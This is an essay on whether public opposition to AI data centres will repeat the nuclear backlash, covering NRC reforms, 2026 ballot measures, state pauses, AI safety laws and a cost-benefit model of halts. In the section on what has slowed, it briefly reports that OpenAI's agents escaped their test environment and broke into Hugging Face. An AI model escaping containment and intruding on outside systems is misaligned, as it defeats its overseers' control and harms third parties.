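In March 2026 officials said they were on course to finish the overhaul by 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Power Magazine reported that by May the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had conceded that some final rules would be late. He said the NRC was not rushing, because much of the technical work had been under way for more than a decade. By December 2026 the order had produced many new rules but no new commercial reactor, so nobody can yet tell how it has affected cost or safety.

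Some changes also affect plants already running. The NRC now relies on shorter environmental reviews for some licence extensions and has scaled back its inspection programme. Nieh justified the inspection changes by citing the industry's high level of safety, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But plants reached that level under the old programme. Since Benson could not establish what caused the improvement, there is little basis for assuming it will continue with less inspection.

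### A reactor for Microsoft

In September 2024 Constellation, an American power company, announced that it would restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island and sell its electricity to Microsoft for twenty years. Microsoft needed power for its data centres, which run AI and other services. The reactor is next to the one that melted in 1979. It ran safely until 2019, when Constellation's predecessor closed it because it could not compete with cheap gas. Constellation first aimed to reopen it in 2028 and later moved the date to 2027.

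The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects that the government is using AI's demand for electricity as an excuse to weaken nuclear safety. *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, which the institute adapted from a report by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, argues that reactors often take ten to twenty years to develop and cannot safely keep up with AI.

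Some of the reforms have little to do with AI. Congress asked for the new licensing framework several years before the rush to build data centres, and a rule written for water-cooled reactors protects no one when a regulator applies it to a different design. But the institute is right to worry about the deadlines. An agency that has to revise almost all its rules in eighteen months has little time to work out which ones prevent accidents and which only add paperwork.

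Benson's results give a rough idea of how faster reviews might affect safety. If longer reviews did cause the lower incident rate, cutting a review from 82 months to 18 would raise the number of incidents by about 80 per cent. Starting from today's low rate, a reactor would then have an incident about every seven weeks, still far less often than in the 1980s. The estimate may not apply to new reactors, since companies now have to settle much more of the design before they start building.

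### What cannot be restored

Constellation expected the restart at Three Mile Island to cost $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kilowatt. The two reactors completed at Vogtle, in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024 cost about $15,700 per kilowatt, including interest, by Pielke's figures. A closed reactor can therefore be extremely valuable, but only until its owner dismantles it. Owners have also set out to restart Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, which closed in 2022 and 2020. Shoreham and Rancho Seco can't be restarted because their owners dismantled them long ago. German companies are now dismantling their closed reactors, and in October 2025 they blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

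Skills are also hard to recover. The Vogtle project had to train about 30,000 workers who had never built a nuclear plant, and its suppliers had to relearn how to make parts to nuclear standards. At times, between 40 and 80 per cent of components failed their tests. Pielke attributes this partly to the lack of experience and partly to starting construction before the design was complete, a mistake that utilities had also made in the 1960s.

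Opponents are only partly to blame for these lost skills, because weak demand and high costs had already stopped reactor orders. France never adopted a full phase-out, but it went years without starting a reactor, and its next one, at Flamanville, took seventeen years to build. Workers can relearn these skills if companies keep building, but the first few plants will cost far more than if construction had never stopped.

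## What has the public fight over AI produced so far?

Americans' fight over AI has mostly been about data centres, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. Voters decided 49 local ballot measures on data centres between January and early December 2026, and sided against the data centres in 46 of them. The governors of New York and Texas also halted approvals. Lawmakers have passed a few rules aimed at dangerous models or uses, but most of those came from negotiations that few voters followed.

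Like a reactor, a data centre is a large building that needs permission, so a town can refuse to rezone land for one even though it has no power to inspect a company's AI model.

### The ballot measures

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40, according to a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Some reports give a total of 47. McCauley (2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*) reaches that figure by including six votes from earlier in the year, all of which also went against data centres. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, have since approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*).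 Ballotpedia lists that as two measures, so as of 5 December the side that wanted limits had won 46 of 49. Towns in Maine and North Dakota vote later in the month.

The 40 results of 3 November differ a good deal in what they do.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | 5 |
| Partial ban, in some towns only on large ones | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Refusal of a particular site or project | 6 |
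| Zoning, financial guarantees or a required later vote | 5 |
| Advisory vote with no legal force | 9 |

The measures in the first three rows are blunt by the test applied to the nuclear rules. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's guide to the votes, reports that many of the bans cover only sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, roughly what 20,000 American homes use. This threshold sorts sites crudely by hazard, since a bigger site strains the local grid more. But the bans would treat a large data centre with its own power supply and a closed cooling system the same as a careless one.

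The six refusals resemble the Rancho Seco vote, because people were judging one proposal in one place. Four of them were refusals to change land in Wilmington, Ohio, from residential to industrial use. The fifth row has the most targeted results. Perry, Ohio, will require developers who want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees. Grove City, also in Ohio, set enforceable standards for a project's effects on the community and will hold a vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

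Voters rejected restrictions only in Harwood, North Dakota, where the proposal was an extra review of some industrial projects, including data centres. That proposal was milder than any of the bans that passed elsewhere. One small town is weak evidence, but these votes show no sign that people preferred a milder measure when offered one.

American voters were much more favourable to nuclear reactors than to data centres, and in 1976 they rejected anti-nuclear measures in seven states. The difference is partly due to who called the votes. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found that 31 of the 38 measures listed by September came from residents' petitions, so most votes took place where opponents had already organised. A town also gives up little by refusing a data centre, because its residents can still use AI that runs elsewhere, whereas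 Californians in 1976 were voting on their own electricity supply.

No state has yet voted on the question. Campaigners in Ohio wanted a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, but they missed the July deadline for 413,487 signatures and now aim for the November 2027 ballot. They may well win if the measure gets on the ballot. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

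Local politicians have noticed the opposition to data centres. Residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, removed their mayor and two city commissioners for supporting a Meta data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications.

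### New York and Texas

Governor Kathy Hochul imposed New York's one-year pause on large data centers by executive order on 14 July 2026. Some reports describe the pause as a law, which is understandable because the legislature had passed a bill that also included a one-year moratorium. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reports that she chose to act alone, and *Hochul to sign less restrictive data center delay* (Post-Journal, 2026) describes her order as less restrictive than the bill. She had not signed the bill when she issued the order, and Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, was still urging her to sign it.

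The order stops the state from granting environmental permits for "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, for up to a year. Hochul said in her press release (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*) that the state would use the time to write rules that protect other electricity customers from the cost of new power lines, and to arrange payments to the towns that host the data centres.

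The pause holds up good and bad projects alike. But unlike California's 1976 halt on reactors, it has an end date, and targeted rules could replace it. Earthjustice wants the state's utility regulator to create a separate class of electricity rates for very large users, so that data centres pay for the supply they need. That would directly address the complaint about bills without restricting the rest of the business.

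Texas began with a more targeted measure. In early August Governor Greg Abbott told regulators and the grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving connections for data centres until they had finished an audit, according to *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026). The grid faced an estimated 474 gigawatts of connection requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is about five times the most power Texans have ever used at once, so developers will surely never build most of what they have proposed.

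Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, explains that a Texas data center project could lose access to the grid if it failed to disclose its owners, finances, water use and effect on the community. This information would help regulators separate serious projects from speculative ones, but every developer had to wait while regulators collected it. Cobler (2026), in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, found that policy experts were unsure whether the audit would curb growth at all, because officials had given few details.

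On 21 September, six weeks before the election, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. ERCOT expected to complete the audit by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

Greg Abbott lost the Texas governor's race to Gina Hinojosa, who had blamed him for the speed of data center construction. She called for a moratorium until legislators had dealt with the effects on water, air, the power supply and property rights, which they could do in a session that runs to the middle of 2027. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the next governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses, and that campaign groups funded by AI investors and executives spent millions to little effect. Ruddock is sympathetic to the opponents of data centers but cautions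 that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and that this was a good year for Democrats everywhere.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez went furthest. In March 2026 they proposed a nationwide halt on building new AI data centres until Congress passed laws ensuring that AI products are safe before release, that workers share in the economic gains rather than simply losing their jobs, and that data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would also restrict exports of computing hardware to countries without similar protections.

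The halt is structured like California's Proposition 15. Only Congress could meet the conditions for ending it, so a company could not end it by building a quieter data centre or a safer model. The conditions also cover so many subjects that a legislator could agree with most of them and still have a reason to keep the halt in place, or to oppose it from the start.

Unlike the local measures, however, the bill treats the safety of AI itself as a reason to stop construction. A national halt would also limit the computing power available for training new models, whereas a ban in one town moves construction to another. Safety advocates disagree about whether to support such halts.

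### What voters were worried about

In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc reports, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The second figure combines AI with data centres, which people may feel differently about, so we can't tell from it how many voters were thinking of the technology and how many of a data centre near them.

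The reasons people give for opposing data centers are mostly about the facilities themselves. Trapnell lists demand for water and electricity, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on the local grid. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Hochul gave much the same reasons for her order, saying "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

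Some of the anger is about fairness. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the same people closing their schools and "giving billions to data centers". The state's tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost $3.3 billion. Developers promise jobs to the town, but many people expect AI to take jobs away elsewhere.

None of this has much to do with the dangers that AI safety researchers worry about most, such as models that carry out cyberattacks, help someone make a biological weapon or act against their developers' wishes. A 25-megawatt limit in Sunbury, Ohio, doesn't reduce these dangers, because the company can train the same model in another county. The people of Sunbury seem to have meant the limit as a rule about noise and power lines. Those are a real problem, but the limit is too broad a response to them.

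Voters may still care about the larger dangers. Stanciuc mentions earlier polls in which people in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race. But no measure on the November ballot dealt with how companies develop or test their models, and a town could not have enforced one that did. Similarly, Californians in 1976 could vote to restrict reactors but not to improve them.

### Rules aimed at the models

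States have more room to regulate AI than they had with reactors. The courts stopped Minnesota from setting its own radiation limits because federal law already covered the subject. No federal law regulated the safety of advanced models in 2025, so California and New York could write their own safety laws.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers companies that train the AI models requiring the most computation. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The hazards the law lists include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out largely by itself, and models that escape their developers' control.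 Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish employees who report a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 is highly targeted but mild. It does not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. A company chooses its own safety limits and can be fined up to $1 million for ignoring them. The law has no equivalent of the AEC's 1973 cooling criteria, which set a temperature that every reactor's fuel had to stay below in an accident.

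Experts and companies shaped California's AI safety law, SB 53, more than voters did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, although Hollywood actors and some employees of AI companies had campaigned for it. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more disclosure and better reporting of incidents. SB 53 followed that approach, and Anthropic endorsed it.

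New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated with the sponsors before she signed it that December, and the final text dropped the prohibition and was close to California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them from January 2027.

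The same governor approved a narrow, mild rule in December, after talks with sponsors and lobbyists, and a broad halt in July of an election year, when people were angry about their bills. Some of that contrast exists because pausing a building permit is easier than defining a safe model.

The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps is an exception to the pattern, because it is narrow and owes a lot to public anger. These apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nude pictures. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were producing huge numbers of sexualised images of women and children, which caused outrage in many countries. European lawmakers then added a ban to an amendment to the EU's AI Act that was already under negotiation. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child abuse, and has applied since 2 December 2026.

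The amendment was originally meant to lighten the Act's burden on companies. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Companies had lobbied for more time, and the technical standards they were supposed to follow were late. The public got a precise rule against a visible, easily understood harm, but a much larger set of rules that few people had heard of was delayed by more than a year.

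| Measure | Date | Who decided | Broad or targeted | Main push behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | September 2025 | California legislature and governor | Targeted, mild | Experts and companies |
| RAISE Act | December 2025 | New York legislature and governor | Targeted, mild | Legislators, experts and companies |
| Sanders bill (not passed) | March 2026 | Congress | Broad | Public anger and safety concerns |
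| New York pause | July 2026 | Governor | Broad, but limited to a year and to large sites | Public anger |
| EU nudification ban | July 2026 | European Parliament and governments | Targeted | Public anger |
| Delay of EU high-risk duties | July 2026 | European Parliament and governments | Loosens targeted rules | Companies and late standards |
| Texas freeze | August 2026 | Governor | Broad, with a targeted audit | Public anger and an overloaded queue |
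| Local bans and moratoria | November 2026 | Voters | Broad | Residents' petitions |
| Perry's financial guarantees | November 2026 | Voters | Targeted | Residents' petition |

### Dissent inside the companies

Some of the people in charge of AI have spoken out while keeping their jobs, unlike the engineers who turned against nuclear power in 1976, who resigned first. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement to the American government. An early copy lists 1,171 names, and the programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

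The signers say their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

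The lab employees who signed the open letter are not asking anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the drafters for separating the groundwork from the decision to use it, and for leaving out the worst dangers, which he thinks was the way to get the most signatures. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes a request for tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. These might include ways to check how much computing power a company or country is using to train a model. Such checks would make it possible to enforce a targeted restriction, which there is hardly any way to do at present.

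Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that soon after the statement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This makes the statement hard to dismiss as public relations, although it is not binding and a sceptic could say that the signers lose nothing by asking for a rule that would also apply to all their competitors.

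These employees want very different things from Ohio voters, and the statement does not mention electricity or water. When Henry Kendall lost patience with the AEC, he went to Ralph Nader and the television audience, but most of the AI industry's dissenters have so far taken their case to the federal government.

### What has slowed

New York's order halted about $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The New York projects equal a little over 1 per cent of the planned 2026 spending, and their builders would have spread the money over several years.

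Local votes have stopped particular projects. In June, 86 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban that applied to at least one data centre almost ready for construction, according to *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). The refusals in Wilmington and Boulder City, Nevada, ruled out specific sites. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many of these projects moved elsewhere.

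Texas matters far more, because the sites under construction there include Stargate Frontier, at 1,820 megawatts, and Nexus Hubbard, at 6,400 megawatts. Nexus Hubbard will mostly serve Anthropic and would use as much power as six large reactors produce. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of the capacity that developers plan to build in the United States. That is the share exposed to new rules, not a forecast of how much the rules will stop, and a good part of the planned capacity would never have been built anyway.

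Any effect on AI models will also come late. Companies trained the models of 2026 in data centers approved in 2025 or earlier, much as the reactors that opened in 1985 had been ordered by 1973. If the Texas freeze lasts through the next legislative session, a shortage of computing power might begin to show in 2028. Developers could avoid some of the shortage by building in other states or abroad.

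The public fight has not visibly slowed the release of new AI models so far. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, with large gains in science, programming and cybersecurity, and an improved version in November. The company did pause parts of its model development in August, but it did so because its own AI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

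## Should AI safety advocates expect the nuclear outcome?

Most of the limits that Americans voted for in November 2026 apply to buildings and do nothing about dangerous models. Someone who knew the nuclear record might have predicted this, reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Widening a fight brings in people with other concerns.
2. Voters and legislatures favour simple rules.
3. Simple rules miss the danger or stop too much.
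4. Such rules are hard to undo.
5. AI is similar enough to nuclear power for the same thing to happen again.

If all of this is true, safety advocates who take their case to the public should expect crude rules that last for decades. But that is a reason to avoid the public only if working quietly gets better results. The AEC overrode its own experts on the Detroit breeder reactor, and advocates working quietly on AI policy have had trouble keeping what they won. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set up transparency rules for AI before the Trump administration rescinded it.

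### Who joins, and what do they want?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht warns that a popular movement would soon lose its focus on safety. He thinks the arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to keep a popular movement together, so organisers would have to draw on worries about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology companies. People who joined for those reasons would gradually take over the movement because their causes are easier to campaign on.

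Polls on data centres support his view of what motivates people. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53 per cent opposed a nuclear plant (Fortune, 2026). Half of the data centre opponents mentioned local resources, 22 per cent quality of life and 20 per cent their living costs (The Washington Times, 2026). Only 14 per cent expressed a negative view of AI in general. People could evidently give several reasons, since these shares add up to more than 100 per cent, but most still did not mention AI itself.

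Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) interprets the anger at data centres differently, as a judgement on AI directed at its most visible part. This view has some merit, since a data centre is the only part of AI that a town can refuse. But much of the wider worry is about who controls AI, and it would remain even if models obeyed their owners perfectly. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) expresses hope that the protests will grow into a working-class movement against "Big Tech billionaires". Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) complains of lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration.

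Some opponents of AI data centres also distrust safety advocates. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) treats the safety positions of OpenAI and Anthropic as mostly marketing and urges organisers to reject the companies' framing of the debate.

Leicht was writing about a movement that safety advocates would build and then lose control of. The data centre backlash grew without them, so they must instead decide whether to join a fight that already has broad support. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. McCoy adds that in a 2025 survey, existential risk (the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future) ranked last among the public's worries about AI in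 every demographic group, and concludes that the issue needs allies. But that low ranking also makes existential risk the easiest concern for a coalition to trade away.

The bill for a national halt on data centres is evidence for both sides, because it addresses AI safety but was not mainly motivated by it. Senator Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk, in February 2026. His bill the next month made the safety of AI products a condition for ending the halt. But as the policy advocate Nat Purser points out in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Sanders's statement began with the environment and electricity bills, moved on to jobs and mentioned safety last.

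### Does a crowd have to ask for a simple rule?

Leicht's other main worry is that a movement can't change its demands. People join for a particular goal, and leaders who drop it look like traitors. But safety experts keep changing their minds about which rules would help. A movement formed around stopping AI at GPT-4's abilities, or around a fixed limit on the computation used in training, would by now be fighting for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, whereas nobody can see the risk of an AI catastrophe go down.

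One answer is that the public can press for a rule and specialists can write it. A legislator who finds an expert's briefing convincing may still do nothing, because no voter has ever raised the subject. Public pressure gives the legislator a reason to act. Something like this happened with the emergency cooling criteria of 1973 and with the inspectorate that the American nuclear industry set up for itself in 1979.

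A simple rule can also be precise. In the 1970s, American campaigners sought a ban on CFCs, chemicals then used in many spray cans. Chemists had warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, so a ban was easy to explain and addressed the actual danger. The European ban on apps that make fake nude pictures is similar. Dangerous AI models are harder to identify, but "no release without an outside test" is almost as simple as "no data centre here".

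Public anger also helped American states keep their freedom to regulate AI models. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht himself credits popular opposition, which figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn took up. California passed its safety law, SB 53, a few months later. Under a moratorium, states might have had to fight AI mainly through rules on land and electricity, much as they fought reactors on economic grounds. In this case public opposition protected states' power to write targeted rules, which counts heavily against the pessimistic argument.

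Leicht, by contrast, thinks the opposition worked because senators believed it was genuine, and that they might have dismissed it if safety donors had been paying for a movement. This fear was reasonable in 2025, but it seems weaker now that so many towns have voted against data centres, mostly for reasons unrelated to those donors.

### Would halting data centres reduce the danger?

Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by Brookings. That was about as many as in all of 2025. But developers can move a blocked project elsewhere. When Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022, companies kept building in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional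 Moratorium on Data Center Development* supports halts but concedes that a local one may push construction into a neighbouring area with weaker protections.

Andy Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI but defends data centres against environmental claims he considers false, thinks state bans on new data centres do almost nothing for safety. He quotes an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centres elsewhere. A ban in a state with as much planned capacity as Texas would surely cause a longer delay, but even ten times the upper estimate is only about four days.

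Masley also argues that bans affect the wrong data centres. Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, often far from neighbours who might object, while most other AI data centres answer users' requests. Bans would therefore make AI slower and more expensive for the public while the most dangerous abilities kept improving. Training and serving users are probably less separate than this, because a company short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training new models, and might cut either.

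The Sanders bill would avoid some of these problems by covering the whole country, but it would also stop much that has little to do with AI. Purser notes that it covers any site of more than 20 megawatts that delivers at least 20 kilowatts to each rack of computers. Companies also use such sites for ordinary business computing, and AI made up only about a quarter of all data centre work in 2025. Besides the conditions on safety, jobs and bills, Congress would have to give communities a veto over data centres, ban subsidies and require union labour before the halt could end.

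The United States has considerable influence over who gets the most advanced chips, and could use it to win international agreement on AI safety. Purser's most important objection is that the bill would instead use it to press other countries to adopt a mixture of American labour and environmental policies, while China is learning to manage without American chips. Masley, however, thinks a national halt with strict export controls might be good policy, and calls this the main way he could be wrong about the backlash.

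Even a national halt to data center construction would only delay advances in AI. Companies would keep improving their methods on the computers they already had, so AI capabilities could jump when construction resumed. The delay would make people safer only if researchers and governments used it to solve problems they could not otherwise have solved in time.

### When is a broad halt worth its cost?

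The answer depends on how large the risk is and how much of it the halt removes:

net benefit = p × f × L − C

A safety measure breaks even when the expected loss it prevents equals its cost. That expected loss is the chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts, multiplied by the fraction of that risk the measure removes and by the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $200 trillion and a broad national halt would cost $2 trillion in delayed medicines, lost income and other forgone benefits. The halt breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, because 1 per cent of $200 trillion is $2 trillion. That means removing a tenth of the risk if it starts at 10 per cent, or half if it starts at 2 per cent.

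Under the table's assumptions, the broad halt removes 20 per cent of the risk, while a targeted rule removes 15 per cent and costs $0.2 trillion. Local bans cost $0.05 trillion and remove none of the risk, or increase it by 1 per cent if they push construction to places with weaker oversight.

| Net benefit, in trillions of dollars | 2% risk | 10% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad national halt | −1.2 | +2.0 | +18.0 |
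| Targeted rule | +0.4 | +2.8 | +14.8 |
| Local bans with no effect on risk | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Local bans that weaken oversight | −0.09 | −0.25 | −1.05 |

At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the targeted rule does best because it gives up much less than the broad halt. The halt does better once the risk passes 18 per cent, so people who think catastrophe is likely can reasonably accept a very broad rule. But a higher risk gives them no reason to accept a wrongly aimed ban that removes none of that risk, and a ban that weakens oversight does more harm the higher the risk is.

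These figures leave out what residents gain from a ban, such as less noise, which may be enough to justify it. They also leave out how supporting a ban affects the targeted rule's chance of passing. At a 10 per cent risk the targeted rule is worth $2.8 trillion, so supporting an otherwise useless ban that costs $0.05 trillion would be worthwhile if it made the rule about 2 percentage points more likely to pass. If it made the rule less likely to pass, it would do further harm. Much of the argument among safety advocates is about which effect it would have.

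### Should safety advocates back the halts anyway?

A reader who replied to Purser's article defended the Sanders bill as a way to build a coalition. People who came to complain about electricity bills would hear about the dangers of AI from someone who took their problem seriously. The reader compared it to the campaign for more housing in American cities, in which free marketeers and socialists work together although many can't stand one another. Some activists would go further and add a clause against untested models to a county's data centre ban. Courts might strike the clause down, but people would have started to ask what an untested model is.

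Masley fears that the bans would instead compete with better rules. Voters may see a candidate who wants to ban data centres as tougher on AI companies than one who wants to regulate their models. A politician who has backed a ban can then claim to have dealt with AI, and anyone who later proposes rules for models has to explain why the public needs a second AI law. Masley also worries that safety advocates will repeat false claims about AI's water use, which many opponents believe. Doing so would lose them the trust they need for their own, stranger-sounding claims. The nuclear record supports him on this, because critics were most successful when they challenged emergency cooling, which several of the AEC's own researchers also doubted.

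Purser fears that a halt led by progressives could turn AI safety into a left-wing cause. Opposition to data centres has not been a left-wing cause so far. Spotlight PA (2026) describes a survey in which 53 per cent of conservative Republicans opposed data centres in their area, compared with 44 per cent of moderate Republicans. The sponsors of the national bill, however, are two of the most left-wing members of Congress. Working with local opponents from both parties would probably carry much less political risk for safety groups than endorsing that bill.

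They would also have less control over who speaks for them. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht had predicted that opponents would blame a movement's worst moments on every safety organisation, including the researchers who advise governments.

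Moderate campaigners can also benefit from radical ones. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group, told Transformer that Insulate Britain's road blockades annoyed the public but drew attention to home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win real changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public can easily tell radical and moderate groups apart. He doubts that it could happen in AI safety, where the same donors might fund both.

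### Are the rules hard to undo?

American states kept their halts on new reactors for decades, and repealing them has not yet led to new reactors. Data centres should recover faster from a local ban, because companies can build a data centre in a few years and engineers can work in another state during the ban. A ten-year national halt would be much more serious. Investors and skilled workers would move to other industries, and companies might have to relearn lost skills, as reactor builders did in Georgia.

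No American agency licenses AI models, so no official yet has the incentives that critics blame for the regulatory ratchet. The industry also has the money to fight rules it dislikes. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI investors and executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026, according to Transformer. Safety rules for AI have so far been easier to weaken than to keep, as the revocation of Biden's order and the delays to the European AI Act show.

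Some crude rules will probably still last, as California's 1976 halt on new nuclear plants has. A town's permanent ban on data centres could survive because nobody bothers to repeal it.

### How alike are reactors and AI?

*The data center question*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, predicts that growing hostility to data centres could affect AI as public opposition affected nuclear power. The two technologies differ in ways that affect how likely this is.

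| | Reactors | Advanced AI | What the difference means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the danger is | Mostly near the plant | Wherever someone can use the model | A local ban protects people less |
| Time to build | About ten years in the 1970s | Months between new models | Detailed rules go out of date sooner |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium | Advanced chips from a few suppliers | Governments can aim rules at the largest projects |
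| Foreign competitors | Their reactors posed little danger to Americans | Chinese companies release models that anyone can download | A halt in one country protects people less |
| What customers notice | The same electricity as from coal | A tool they use themselves | A ban on AI itself would meet more resistance |

A town that kept out a reactor was safer from a meltdown, but refusing a data centre does not protect it from a dangerous model. Once a developer has published a model, anyone with enough computing power can copy and run it, and no planning decision can undo the release. Local restrictions on AI are therefore even less likely to address the danger than local restrictions on reactors were.

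The concentrated supply of chips makes a targeted national or international rule more practical. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so governments could in principle track large training projects much as inspectors track enriched uranium. Tracking would not help with models that people can already download, and better methods may let developers do more with fewer chips. The closest nuclear precedent is the effort to stop the spread of weapons, which tracked the dangerous material and let most power plants keep running.

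Slow growth in electricity demand did more than opponents did to halt American reactor construction, while AI companies are spending more every year. The same amount of opposition would therefore slow AI much less than it slowed nuclear power, unless AI companies ran out of money for some other reason.

That also weakens the case that AI could be stopped as undramatically as nuclear construction was. Some people who want to stop AI are encouraged that the United States went decades with almost no new reactors, without a police state, while the rest of the economy kept growing and no other country raced ahead with radically better designs. They think a mixture of rules and costs could do the same to AI. But utilities mostly gave up on reactors they no longer wanted, whereas a government that halted AI would be stopping something that companies and users want very much. Smoke from the extra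 coal burned in place of nuclear power also killed people. At best, the nuclear record suggests that a halt could last about fifty years, not that it could be permanent.

Others in the same circles say the slogan that over-regulation killed nuclear power, which people often use as a warning about AI, is misleading. One of them has tried to describe the AI equivalent, which sounds far-fetched. Regulators would keep changing the rules during training runs until AI cost more than the workers it competes with. Engineers would then leave, and nobody would know how to build a large model cheaply. The reply is that regulation did play a large part in making reactors uncompetitive. But it explains much more of the rise in cost than of the halt in construction, so the slogan is a poor guide even to nuclear power.

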